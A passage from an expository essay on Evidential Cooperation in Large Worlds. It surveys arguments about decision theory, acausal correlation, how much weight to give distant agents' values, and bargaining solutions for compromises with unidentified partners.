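Some mistakes may be irreversible. Finnveden worries that people might make unwise commitments because they think others are about to commit first, or might learn certain facts too early. He says careful thought might recommend, for example, keeping early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent, but that careless thought could increase the danger. He does not conclude that people should keep quiet about ECL. Premature commitments are uncooperative because they risk making everyone worse off, so wider knowledge of ECL might discourage them.

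Wei Dai, known for his work on updateless decision theories, thinks humans are unlikely to solve decision theory well enough, in the time available, to specify the theory an AI should use for decisions as consequential as whether to engage in ECL. In a comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, he says he would instead try to ensure that AI is philosophically competent and have it solve decision theory fully before it makes such decisions. Chi replied that she agreed with much of this, and that she had not committed fully to the subject partly because of a lack of exciting ideas for interventions.

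A team seeking funding on Manifund responds to the same danger in nearly the opposite way. Its proposal, *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, warns that handling acausal interactions badly could lose all of humanity's resources, even in a future where AI shares human values. The team wants to test ways of changing how AI systems reason about decisions, and to persuade developers to use those methods in training leading models. It would do this while the theory is still unsettled, whereas Dai would have the AI settle the theory first. The team's approach is riskier if its members misunderstand the theory. Dai's depends on somebody being able to recognise philosophical competence in an AI, and on the AI not making important decisions before it has that competence.

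### What would count as an answer

For practical purposes, an agent only needs to answer the four questions that ECL leaves open well enough to choose between the acts available to her.

Of the four questions, the one about decision theory looks the furthest from an answer. Rejecting CDT would not be enough to settle it. Chi and Aldred report an argument by Sylvester Kollin that functional decision theory might not support cooperation as broad as ECL requires. The termite case also pushes some people towards updateless theories, on which the homeowner follows the policy she would have chosen before any letter arrived. But anyone who accepts such a theory must then decide how much she should imagine not knowing. Few people would want to follow the policy they would have chosen as children, perhaps in a religion they have since left. Carlsmith says he doesn't know how to pick the right standpoint,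 which may be one that nobody has ever occupied.

On correlation, she needs a defensible range for the ratio of her influences that falls entirely on one side of the threshold for the act she is considering. She also needs to know which way the influence runs. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Chi and Aldred tentatively conclude that Alice should help Charlie rather than Bob. If she helps the agent who influences her, this is evidence that Bob helps the agent who influences him, who is Alice. Theorists can make progress on such puzzles with small models. The size of the ratio is harder to settle, because nobody can check an estimate against the choices of distant agents.

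What other agents value is probably the easiest question to make progress on, at least in outline. She needs only a rough idea of which concerns are common among agents who are both powerful and inclined to cooperate. Finnveden notes that some humans already hold universe-wide values, which is evidence that evolved minds can come to hold them. He has only basic guesses about aliens in general, such as that they would like access to more space and would prefer cooperative neighbours. Researchers could study which values evolution tends to favour before we meet any aliens. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues for such research, mainly because our own AI might one day meet aliens, and its author knew of nobody working on it. The findings would be less useful if many of the cooperators were misaligned AIs, whose values Chi and Aldred expect to be more varied.

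Which compromise to choose is the one question an agent can't answer by herself. Even a very good argument for a particular set of weights helps her only if the other cooperators are likely to find and accept it too, so an answer would have to include a reason to expect that they will. Treutlein's bargaining model makes the problem precise enough to study, but a unique solution in the model would not be enough if distant agents started from different assumptions.

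### If the answers never come

Philosophers may never agree on a decision theory, and a deliberation ladder has no obvious top. An agent who changes nothing until every question is settled may therefore wait forever. She would then act the same way as someone who had decided to ignore ECL, except perhaps for the time she spent on research.

Bostrom compares the problem with chess. Players can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and then judge the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces they have left and how safe their king is. A cooperation heuristic could serve as such a sign for someone who has thought about ECL for a while and has to stop. But chess players trust their signs because they have long experience of winning and losing, and nobody has comparable experience of cooperating with distant civilisations. Still, Bostrom's own tentative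 signs of a good position include more international peace and cooperation and a greater capacity to deliberate wisely as a civilisation, which resemble the advice to act cooperatively now.

None of these writers defends waiting until every question is settled. Finnveden leaves most long-run questions to successors but still lists changes to present priorities. Carlsmith advises caution and thinks the subject deserves attention. Dai comes closest, since he wants a full solution to decision theory before AI makes highly consequential decisions, but in his comment he doesn't ask an upside-focused person to put off doing a downside-focused colleague a favour.

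## The case for leaving one's plans unchanged, and how much weight other values get

An agent can accept the argument for ECL and still carry on as before. This differs from waiting, because she doesn't expect to learn anything that would change her plans. She thinks the agents correlated with her either want much the same things as she does or want things she can't discover. In both cases, the best she can do for the whole group is to pursue her own goals.

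Jim Buhler makes this case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* ("cause prio" means cause prioritisation, or deciding which problems to work on). He fully accepts that any human should engage in ECL in theory, but doubts that this should change what anyone does in practice. He wrote the essay in 2023 and published it later, with some reluctance. He warns that it may not reflect his current views, that it overstates even the views he held in 2023, and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

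### When ECL would make a difference

Buhler imagines Alice, who wants to spend her career reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. A talk on ECL convinces her that she should instead maximise a compromise between her values and those of the agents correlated with her. He thinks this would make a real difference to what she does only if three conditions hold:

1. A non-trivial number of the agents correlated with her have values different from hers.
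2. She can find out what those values are and how common each one is, well enough to derive a compromise utility function or at least a useful cooperation heuristic.
3. She knows of actions that serve the compromise better than pursuing her own goals would.

He leaves open whether enough correlated agents have other values, and whether Alice could find suitable actions. He argues that she should start by assuming that she doesn't know what the others want, and that she serves the compromise best by doing what she would have done anyway. He calls this assumption the no-big-deal prior, and would give it up only for a good argument that she can know more.

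One reason to start by leaving one's plans unchanged is that there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing. Someone who acts on a poor guess about distant agents' values is therefore more likely to give something up for nothing than to gain from trade. Buhler quotes Gloor, who similarly wondered whether humans can get enough of the details right to gain anything.

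Oesterheld's advice to favour widely shared concerns is meant for people in Alice's position, since it requires only a rough idea of what evolved agents tend to want. Buhler agrees that people have some minor clues about what superrational agents across the universe value, but he denies that these clues tell Alice much about the particular agents who correlate with her.

### From a shared origin to shared values

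The clues would help Alice if the agents correlated with her were a fair sample of all superrational agents, but Buhler argues that they are not. When two agents make correlated decisions, the most likely reason is a common origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. Convergence from different starting points is much less likely. That common origin probably also strongly influences their values. So if Alice learns that her decisions correlate with Alix's, she has strong evidence that Alix's values are not those of a randomly chosen superrational agent.

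Buhler expects little disagreement about origin's influence on values, so he argues mostly for the claim that correlation usually comes from a common origin. He thinks two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information similarly enough that the same evidence would lead them to the same beliefs about whether they correlate, and have come across similar enough evidence. In his view, Oesterheld often writes as if compatible decision theories were enough.

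Humans are too erratic to meet these requirements easily. Alice might react differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. If two versions of her hear it on different days, their beliefs may not correlate, even though they have almost everything in common. Buhler, for example, says that on an ambitious day he looks for reasons to believe that another agent correlates with him, estimates how likely this is, and calculates whether to cooperate. On other days he assumes that such reasons aren't worth looking for, and defects.

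Buhler then imagines Alice playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Almost anyone would bet that she is more likely to correlate with herself before lunch than with a superrational agent from somewhere in the universe who shares no origin with her. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually do so because of common descent, and only rarely because of convergent evolution.

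The lunch example doesn't quite establish what he needs. It makes it plausible that an agent with a history like Alice's is more likely than a stranger to correlate with her. But there may be so many strangers that they still make up most of the agents correlated with her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every two agents with a history and values like hers there are two million strangers with other values. One of the two correlates perfectly with her, and so does one stranger in a thousand. Then 2,000 of every 2,001 agents correlated with her are strangers.

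Even so, she may have little reason to help strangers. If each of the 2,001 correlated agents gives one unit of benefit to the values of someone picked at random from the whole population, her values receive only about 0.002 units in total. If each agent serves its own values instead, hers receive what she produces for them herself. She should therefore prefer that they all help strangers only if this produces about 500 times as much benefit as serving their own values.

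If the correlated agents instead know whom to help and direct their 2,001 units only to one another's values, Alice's values receive one unit, and sharing is better whenever it produces more than keeping. Oesterheld gets the same result in an example where all the cooperators correlate perfectly and help only one another. An agent's own values then have no priority over anyone else's. So the weight Alice should give to other values could be anywhere from a five-hundredth to one, depending on how well she and the agents like her can tell what the correlated strangers want.

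Buhler considers two ways Alice might find out. She could assume that the correlated agents *who have other values* are a fair sample of superrational agents, even if correlated agents as a whole are not. He replies that these agents too must have followed one of the few paths that lead to a correlation with Alice, and that it would be very surprising if agents were about equally likely to follow one whatever their values. She would also have to estimate how many of them there are for each correlated agent who shares her values, and he knows of no way to do this.

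Alternatively, she could study the paths themselves and predict which values go with each. Buhler thinks this would take extremely accurate simulations that track the effects of tiny differences. Their results would apply only to Alice, and he doubts she would find gains from trade large enough to justify running them. He thinks rougher simulations wouldn't help either, because there are no easy gains for her to find.

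He admits that his argument relies on intuitions and simplifies it by treating correlation as all or nothing. If influence comes in degrees, the fragility of human reasoning counts against ECL less than it first seems to. Changes of mood weaken Alice's influence over agents who share her values as well as over those who don't. If both influences fall by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, and in a large enough universe so does her decision. The link between origin and values is a stronger objection because it lowers the ratio.

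Finnveden's work on relative influence shows that a larger universe doesn't make up for a very low ratio of correlated agents with other values to all correlated agents. So Buhler may not need to concede, as he does in a footnote, that the gains from trade might be fairly large even when that ratio is tiny, if the total number of correlated agents is enormous or infinite.

### Whether anyone but a copy correlates

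An earlier comment by DiGiovanni, on functional decision theory (FDT), goes further. FDT treats an agent's choice as the output of a decision procedure that other agents may also be running. If Alice follows FDT, logic alone implies that anyone else who follows it will make the same decision in the same problem. This seems to provide a secure basis for cooperation with agents who have other values.

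DiGiovanni doubts that it is, because of Sylvester Kollin's argument, which Chi and Aldred also report. No real agent can do the calculations that ideal FDT requires. Each has to approximate expected utilities and choose how to turn what it senses into the concepts in its world model. Two agents are extremely unlikely to do this in exactly the same way unless they are exact copies, and exact copies have the same values, so they have nothing to trade.

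Copies could still have something to coordinate. Oesterheld describes an agent who wants the universe to contain at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis and doesn't care about any more. If all her copies work on it, most of their effort is wasted. But coordinating copies is a much smaller role for ECL than trade between agents with different values. DiGiovanni has not come across a version of FDT that gives agents influence over anyone except exact copies without assuming what is in dispute.

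This objection is stronger against relying on FDT than against relying on EDT. A logical implication between two procedures can fail if they differ even slightly. EDT only requires that one agent's choice makes another's more likely, and an imperfect resemblance can be enough for that, as it was for the near copies in the prisoner's dilemma.

DiGiovanni's December 2025 post, *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is harder to answer in this way. It sketches a model of decision-making on which agents should plausibly expect to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. An agent could then have real influence over people with other values and still lose by cooperating, as in Chi and Aldred's million-agent model when that influence is low relative to her influence over people who share her values.

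In another comment, DiGiovanni says there is a considerable probability that very intelligent agents will not all settle on the same decision procedure. If they did, their decisions would be correlated even if their values differed. Well-informed people still disagree about what it means to succeed in decision theory's thought experiments, which he takes as evidence that there may be nothing for intelligent agents to converge on.

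### Why values might matter less than this

Oesterheld (2017) was sceptical of the worry about close copies because a decision theory determines so little about the agents who use it. Two followers of EDT can estimate conditional probabilities by quite different methods and have entirely different values. He also used the point that decision theory doesn't set an agent's goals to answer a moral realist who believes that all rational agents will eventually discover the same moral truths, which would leave nobody to trade with. He added that cooperators don't all need to have found the one correct decision theory.

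This is a better reply to the moral realist than to Buhler, because it shows that an agent with almost any values could reason as Alice does, while Buhler's claim is about which agents actually do. Oesterheld thinks it very unlikely that values and ways of deciding are correlated strongly enough in practice to make superrationality much less important, but he offers no measurement of this. He also leaves open whether superrational agents would cluster by how strongly they correlate with each other, and notes that the question matters most if correlations are especially strong among agents with the same values.

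Oesterheld is more confident that cooperation won't backfire by making other agents less likely to cooperate. If Alice learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, she would hardly lower her estimate of how many others do. Mathematics also limits how far agents' choices can be opposed. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C. For $n$ agents who each either cooperate or defect, he uses covariance, a measure of how far two choices vary together. An average agent's covariances with all the others can add up to as much as $(n-1)/4$, but never to less than $-1/4$. In a large population, the positive links can therefore total far more than the negative ones, though an unusual agent might still have mostly negative links.

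A more direct reply to Buhler is Finnveden's point that the argument for cooperating is almost the same whatever values a person starts with. He also gives a counter-argument, that a person's decision may be evidence mainly about people like her. Whether this holds depends on what she already knows. According to *Implications of ECL*, most of her evidence about how people in general respond to ECL comes from watching what others decide, so her own decision adds little to it. Her decision may add much more to what she knows about people especially similar to her.

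An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose she has watched 99 people consider the argument, and predicts that others will act on it about as often as they did. Her own decision is the hundredth case, so it changes her prediction for everyone by one percentage point. Now suppose she believes that people with her values respond differently from everyone else, and she has observed only four of them. Her decision is the fifth case in that group, so it changes her prediction for the group by 20 percentage points, and her prediction for everyone else by at most one. The ratio of her influences is then at most a twentieth, compared with 1 when she treats everybody alike.

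Her exact copies matter less here than one might expect. Her decision is the best possible evidence about what they will do, but *Implications of ECL* points out that weak evidence about a sufficiently larger group matters more. The important question is therefore whether her decisions are unusually informative about some fairly broad group of agents, and whether its members tend to share her values.

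Chi and Aldred's distinction between total and relevant acausal influence limits which similarities between agents count. An agent's total influence includes everyone about whom her choices are evidence, while her relevant influence is the part she can use deliberately to further her values. Suppose Alice gives to charity out of kindness, and this is evidence that many kind people elsewhere do the same. To use this fact, she has to think about it. But once she gives *because* her giving is evidence about others, she is no longer deciding as most kind people do. Her relevant influence therefore plausibly extends only to agents who also take acausal influence seriously.

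This makes Alice's usable influence much smaller, but that is not necessarily another reason to leave her plans unchanged, because it also excludes many of the agents most like her. Someone with the same upbringing and values who has never thought about acausal influence no longer counts against cooperating, because Alice's decision to cooperate on acausal grounds is not evidence about him. The ratio of her influences could rise or fall, depending on which agents remain.

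Chi and Aldred suggest that the details of an agent's situation might not matter much among the agents who remain, because all of these agents face the same abstract decision about whether to commit to a policy of cooperation. They also describe the opposite view, that the factors that shape how an agent decides also shape what she values. Buhler's account of his own ambitious and unambitious days gives that view some support, since he faced the same abstract decision on both kinds of day.

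These arguments make both high and low ratios plausible. Nobody can measure the ratio directly, but one can work out how much each possible ratio would change what an agent does.

### A formula for helping broadly

Finnveden built a model to estimate how much ECL adds to the importance of making a misaligned AI behave better towards distant civilisations, but it applies to any act that helps a broad range of values. In the model, an agent can either benefit her own values by $x$ units, where $x$ is less than 1, or benefit the values of a randomly chosen distant civilisation by 1 unit. The aim is to find how small $x$ must be before she should help the other civilisation.

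Suppose there are $N$ distant civilisations. The overlap between her values and those of civilisation $i$ is $v_i$, which is 1 if she cares as much about benefits to that civilisation's values as about benefits to her own, and 0 if she is indifferent to them. Her acausal influence over civilisation $i$ is $c_i$, the probability that it takes the act matching hers. Otherwise, its behaviour is independent of hers.

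Without ECL, helping a random civilisation is worth the average overlap to her,

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i,$$

so she should do it whenever $x$ is less than $f$.

With ECL, she also has to count what her choice is evidence for. If she benefits her own values, there is an additional probability $c_i$ that civilisation $i$ benefits its own values by $x$ units, which is worth $x v_i$ to her. If she helps at random, there is an additional probability $c_i$ that civilisation $i$ does so too. This is worth $f$ to her, just as her own random help is. When $N$ is very large, her own act is negligible compared with these sums. She should therefore help at random when

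$$f\sum_i c_i > x\sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x < f\,\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i v_i}.$$

Without ECL the limit on $x$ was $f$, so ECL multiplies the value of random help by the fraction on the right. The numerator is her total influence over the civilisations in the model, and the denominator is the same influence weighted by how much each civilisation shares her values.

Two averages make the fraction easier to estimate. Let $a$ be her average influence weighted by overlap in values, and $b$ her average influence weighted by lack of overlap:

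$$a = \frac{\sum_i c_i v_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-v_i)}{\sum_i (1-v_i)}.$$

The overlaps add up to $fN$, and the lacks of overlap to $(1-f)N$. The bottom of the fraction is therefore $afN$, and the top is $afN + b(1-f)N$. Dividing one by the other gives the multiplier:

$$1 + \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

The ratio $b/a$ is her influence over civilisations with other values relative to her influence over those that share hers. Buhler, DiGiovanni and their critics disagree about this ratio.

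### What the numbers come to

Finnveden estimates $f$ for evolved civilisations with universe-wide values. He gives a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure matters. In that case, he supposes that a third of those civilisations' values would favour the same thing. He gives a two-thirds chance that he will end up with complex values that depend on the accidents of human history. He would then value benefits to distant evolved civilisations 10 per cent as much as benefits to his own values. The weighted average is about 0.18, although he notes that this averaging is not obviously right for someone unsure of their own values.

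He feels "pretty clueless" about $b/a$ and guesses that it is a third. The table shows the results of this guess and three others, all with $f$ at 0.18. The last column shows how much a benefit to a random civilisation is worth to the agent, compared with an equal benefit to her own values. Without ECL, this figure would be 18 per cent.

| Relative influence, $b/a$ | Multiplier | Weight on a random civilisation's values |
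|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.14 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 26% |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 100% |

If her influence over civilisations with other values is only 3 per cent as strong as over those that share hers, ECL makes broad help 14 per cent more valuable. This would change her plans only if she had already been close to choosing broad help. So a defender of the no-big-deal prior only has to show that correlation across values is weak. But if her influence over both groups is equally strong, she should care about a random civilisation's values as much as her own, and most people would have to change their plans a great deal.

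Finnveden calls his inputs terrible and discourages taking them too seriously. He suspects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. With $f$ at 0.18, a multiplier of 1.5 corresponds to a $b/a$ of about 0.11, while a multiplier of 10 would require her to have more influence over civilisations that don't share her values than over those that do. When the two influences are equal, the multiplier is $1/f$, so it can reach 10 only if $f$ is 0.1 or lower. The upper part of his range therefore depends on distant civilisations having less in common with us than he supposed, as well as on a strong correlation with them.

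A large multiplier doesn't always mean that other values get much weight. Suppose $f$ is 0.01 and $b/a$ is 0.03. The multiplier is then about 4, but an agent who cared 1 per cent as much about a random civilisation's values as about her own now cares only 4 per cent as much. Finnveden explains that the two reasons for caring are roughly additive, since the final weight is

$$f + \frac{b}{a}(1-f).$$

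ECL can add little to the value of broad help for someone who already cares a lot about distant civilisations. If $f$ is 0.5, for example, it can at most double that value. The proportional increase can be large for someone who cares very little about them, but she can still reasonably spend most of her effort on her own goals.

Finnveden points to Oesterheld's argument that values and decision theory are independent, and to a post on wagers, for other discussions of $b/a$. In a comment, a reader objects that the wager is only a reason to assume a correlation with agents who aren't exact copies, and that those agents may still share one's values.

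### Who drops out, and what has to match

Civilisations she can't influence have a $c_i$ of zero, so they add nothing to either sum in the multiplier. Finnveden thinks civilisations with purely local values belong in this group, because his reason for thinking about ECL is to benefit his universe-wide values, and they have no corresponding reason. The multiplier therefore doesn't depend on how common they are, which makes him more comfortable with the model.

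Civilisations beyond her influence can still affect the weight. Suppose the number of civilisations doubled, and the new ones were all beyond her influence, had values she didn't care about, and were as likely as the others to receive random help. The multiplier would still be about 2.5. But half of all random help would go to civilisations that give nothing in return, so $f$ would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, and the weight on a random civilisation's values would fall from 45 per cent to about 23 per cent. As in the example of Alice and the strangers, cooperation is worth more when cooperators can avoid helping those who don't cooperate.

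The multiplier depends much more heavily on an assumption about the other civilisations' options. Finnveden assumes that if an agent benefits her own values by $x$ units, each civilisation matches this by benefiting its own values by $x$ units, and that if she gives a random civilisation 1 unit, each of the others also gives a random civilisation 1 unit. This is plausible if they face a choice like hers, for example between aligning AI with their own values and making it more cooperative towards others. It may also hold if their options look different, provided they weigh broad help against their own values and make a similar calculation.

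He calls the assumption a bit shaky but acceptable for a first analysis. It means that others would appreciate her help about as much as she would appreciate theirs, and that her opportunity to help is not unusually good or bad. If everyone else's random help produced only half a unit, the multiplier of 2.5 would fall to about 1.3. An unusually good opportunity of her own wouldn't make up for this, because her act is such a small part of the total.

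Matching acts are easier to find if they can be as abstract as a shared way of deciding, as Finnveden proposes in *Asymmetric ECL*. But each agent then needs more judgement to work out what to do in its own situation, so Buhler's worries about mood and upbringing apply more strongly.

### Distant civilisations controlled by AI

The figures so far leave out civilisations controlled by misaligned AIs. Finnveden at first assumes humans have no relevant correlation with them, then asks what would change if they did. He doesn't expect these civilisations to be significantly more numerous than those whose values come from evolved species. He also thinks the arguments for cooperating with them are weaker than those for cooperating with evolved species that haven't yet built advanced AI. He therefore concludes that including them wouldn't more than double the value of broad help.

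To see why, suppose the two groups are equally large and the AIs' values don't overlap with hers at all. The AIs then add to her total influence but not to her influence over civilisations that share her values. If she had as much influence over the average AI civilisation as over the average evolved one, the multiplier would double from about 2.5 to 5. If she had a tenth as much, it would rise only to about 2.8.

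Buhler's argument also implies a weaker link with AIs. Humans and distant evolved aliens both come from natural selection, whereas an AI comes from another species' attempt to design a mind. The AI may also already control its civilisation, so its options may differ from those of people who are still deciding how to build an AI. But if the reasoning behind ECL is much the same whatever one values, it might be much the same for an AI. Finnveden bases his judgement on the present state of the arguments, and he finds it plausible that on reflection he would think cooperation with misaligned AIs just as reasonable.

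Some distant agents may be neither evolved creatures nor AIs built by evolved creatures. Finnveden thinks these agents matter little if the two sides seldom try to benefit or harm each other. But if most of the benefit from broad help went to them, his calculation would leave out most of what mattered.

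## Whether a compromise can be struck with partners one cannot identify

Even if an agent has enough influence over people with other values to make cooperation worthwhile, she gains only if they aim at the same compromise as she does. She can't ask them which one they have in mind.

Even agents who want the same final result can fail to reach it. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two agents can produce any pair of benefits that adds up to 1, including pairs in which one of them loses. Without a deal each gets 0, and both want to end up with 1 each. They succeed if each splits her contribution evenly, or if each produces 2 for herself and takes 1 away from the other. But if one splits evenly and the other favours herself, the first ends up with −0.5 and the second with 2.5. Treutlein thinks such cases are unlikely in practice, because both agents would have to face exactly the same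 fixed rate of exchange between their values. If they did, an even split would still be the obvious choice.

It is harder to choose among compromises that give the parties different shares of the gains.

### Finding a meeting point

Treutlein starts with two players who know everything about each other. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend units on either player's values. A unit spent on Alice's values is always worth 1 to her. Bob's values have diminishing returns in each place, so $x$ units spent on them in one place are worth $\sqrt{2x}$ to him. Half a unit is worth 1 to him, but 2 units are worth only 2.

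If each player spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Both can do better by trading. Nobody has yet spent anything on Bob's values where Alice is, so even a small amount spent on them there helps Bob a lot, and he can spend some of his own units on Alice's values in return. A deal captures all the possible gains only if both players spend the same amount on Bob's values. The table shows three of the many deals that meet this condition.

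| Amount each spends on Bob's values | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| 2.50 | 10.0 | 4.47 |

Alice takes all the gains in the top row and Bob takes them all in the bottom row. The middle row is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the players' gains over the no-deal outcome.

Treutlein suggests that this solution could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. It is the only rule that meets four plausible conditions. No player can gain more without another getting less. The outcome stays the same if a player's utilities are rescaled or if the players' names are swapped. If some players took their payoffs and left, the rest would reach the same result by bargaining again among themselves. Players who take turns making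 offers, with a small risk each time that talks collapse, also end up close to this solution.

The main rival to the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for. If two players with identical values and a third with different values divide a gain of 1, this rule gives half to the pair's shared values, whereas the Nash solution gives them two thirds. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution treats the pair more sensibly. He also reports that Google Scholar searches find over ten times as many papers about the Nash solution, though he grants that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain some of this. Popularity among economists on Earth is weak evidence about what distant civilisations would find obvious, and the Nash solution's simplicity is a better reason to expect them to find it.

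Oesterheld had proposed another way to set the weights in the compromise utility function, which was to rescale everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes and then add them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave a cooperator worse off than no deal would. In his example, each player chooses between two acts. The table lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

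| | Second player takes act A | Second player takes act B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player takes act A** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **First player takes act B** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

If both players act for themselves, they choose A and each get 0. Their payoffs vary equally, so rescaling doesn't change which outcome has the highest total, and the rule selects the one where the first player gets −1 and the second gets 3. The first player gets nothing in return, because the second player can't do anything to make up for her loss. Treutlein thinks rational players would refuse to join such a compromise.

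Agents can sometimes aim at different compromises without losing much. Suppose Alice acts on the top row of the earlier table and Bob on the bottom row, each following the deal that favours them. Alice then gets 11.25 and Bob gets about 3.82, almost as much as under the Nash solution. A mismatch was disastrous in the even-split example because one agent could impose large losses on the other at a fixed rate. If distant agents have options like Alice and Bob's, they only need to aim at roughly the same compromise.

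### What counts as having no deal

The Nash solution measures gains relative to the outcome without a deal. In ordinary bargaining, this is what happens when talks fail, but in ECL there are no talks. The natural assumption is that, without a deal, each agent would serve her own values.

A player might do better if the no-deal outcome is a threat she could carry out. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if both act for themselves, but one of them could instead act so that she gets 2 and the other gets −3. If this counts as the no-deal outcome, the Nash solution gives 4.75 to the player who threatens and 2.5 to the other, which is less than the 3 the other would have got if neither had bargained. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but he regards the choice of a no-deal outcome as an open problem.

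The cooperators also have to settle whom to include in the deal. Suppose each of three players can produce 3 for herself. The first two can each produce 2.5 for each member of their pair, or 2 for each of the three players. The third can offer the others only 0.5 each. The Nash solution gives the first two players about 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the first two can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to leave her out.

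Leaving someone out can make her worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In one three-player game, the first two players get 5 each when everyone acts for herself, and the third gets 15 because she benefits from what the others do for themselves. If the first two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and she gets only 5. No deal can give her 15 and the others as much as they get as a pair. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the outcome in which everyone acts for herself as the baseline for measuring gains. He proves that a stable deal always exists if benefits add up across places and outsiders can make their own deals but can't make threats, though the cooperators would still have to find that deal independently.

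### Partners known only by type

In ECL, nobody knows who the other players are. Treutlein therefore gives each player a private type, which consists of her values and her options for furthering everyone's values. A player knows her own type, and if it is $t$, she assigns probability $p(t' \mid t)$ to any other player having type $t'$. All players derive these beliefs from the same prior probability distribution.

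Suppose there are $n$ agents, that agents of the same type act alike, and that what each agent produces in her own place simply adds up. Let $\alpha_{t',t}$ be the benefit that an agent of type $t'$ produces for the values of type $t$. An agent of type $t$ can then expect

$$\alpha_{t,t} + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\,\alpha_{t',t}.$$

The first term is what she produces for herself, which hardly matters when $n$ is large. Now let $\beta$ describe what everyone would produce under a compromise. She gains from it when

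$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,(\beta_{t',t} - \alpha_{t',t}) > p(t \mid t)\,(\alpha_{t,t} - \beta_{t,t}).$$

The left side is what she gains when agents of other types cooperate, and the right side is what she loses when agents of her own type do. She can compare the two without identifying any partner, because she only needs to know how common each type is and what its members would do for her values. If she doubts that agents of some type reason as she does, she can give that type less weight. This weighting brings back Finnveden's comparison between an agent's influence over those who share her values and her influence over those who don't.

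The condition compares outcomes in which everyone cooperates or nobody does. To show that an individual has reason to cooperate, Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In an ordinary equilibrium, each player treats the others' acts as fixed and chooses the best response to them. If benefits add up across places, everyone then serves her own values. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a belief about how their acts are correlated, and each act they might take is the best one given what it indicates about the others' acts.

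His example is a prisoner's dilemma with two equally likely types of agent. Cooperating produces 2 for each type's values, while defecting produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. Agents of the same type always make the same choice. With one other player, cooperating is worth at most 4 to the agent, with 2 coming from her and 2 from the other player. Defecting is worth at least 4.5, because she produces 3 herself and the other player, who has a 50% chance of sharing her type, adds an expected 1.5. So she should defect, however strongly the two types' choices are correlated.

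With ten other players, cooperating is worth 22 if the other type also cooperates, and defecting is worth 18 if the other type also defects. Universal cooperation can now be a dependency equilibrium. Cooperating is better whenever it raises the probability that the other type cooperates by more than 60 percentage points, so the correlation doesn't have to be perfect. This threshold falls towards 50 points as the number of players grows.

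Treutlein also proves that any compromise is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as when all serve their own values. He supposes each agent believes that the others will serve only their own values if she departs from the compromise, so she can't expect to gain by departing. The Nash solution is therefore an equilibrium, but so are many other deals. Even the deal that left a threatened player with 2.5 is one, since she may believe that the other player will carry out the threat if she refuses.

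An agent can't tell from dependency equilibria which compromise to expect. Treutlein says he has not modelled uncertainty about which bargaining solution others will choose, and his case for the Nash solution depends on a judgement about what other minds would find natural. He also doubts that an agent can first work out what her choice indicates about others and then decide, since they face the same question about her, so he sees no principled line between ECL and acausal trade. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, thought this problem was closely connected to some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

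### How doubt about partners shrinks the gains

Even if cooperators find the same compromise, their gains depend on how likely they think others are to have different values. Treutlein examines this in a case with two types of agents that are equally common overall. Each agent believes that any other agent probably shares its values, and everyone follows the Nash solution.

In one version, the benefit to a type's values is the square root of the resources an agent spends on them. In another, it is the logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount. The table shows how much each type gains compared with no deal, according to his formulas. The logarithmic column assumes each agent has a billion units of resources.

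| Probability that another agent has the other values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns and a probability of one half, each agent spends half her resources on each type's values. When the probability falls to a quarter, she spends only 10 per cent on the other type's values. She then expects fewer partners, and each does less for her. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied a similar model of acausal trade, called this a double decrease.

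Gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns because giving away resources only slightly reduces the benefit to an agent's own values. An agent with a billion units who gives away a quarter of them reduces that benefit by only about 1.4 per cent. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so abundant that reaching an agreement matters far more than getting a larger share.

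Buhler's claim that correlated agents mostly share one's values therefore weakens the case for some kinds of trade more than others. If nine in ten correlated agents share its values, an agent with square-root returns gains almost nothing from even a perfect compromise. An agent with logarithmic returns gains more, but that case applies to someone with enormous resources, and few people deciding how to spend their careers have them.

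Both versions assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities. Treutlein says that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis. He is also unsure what happens if there are as many types as agents. Each type might then have so few members that an agent's act would matter again, as it does in a game with only a few players.

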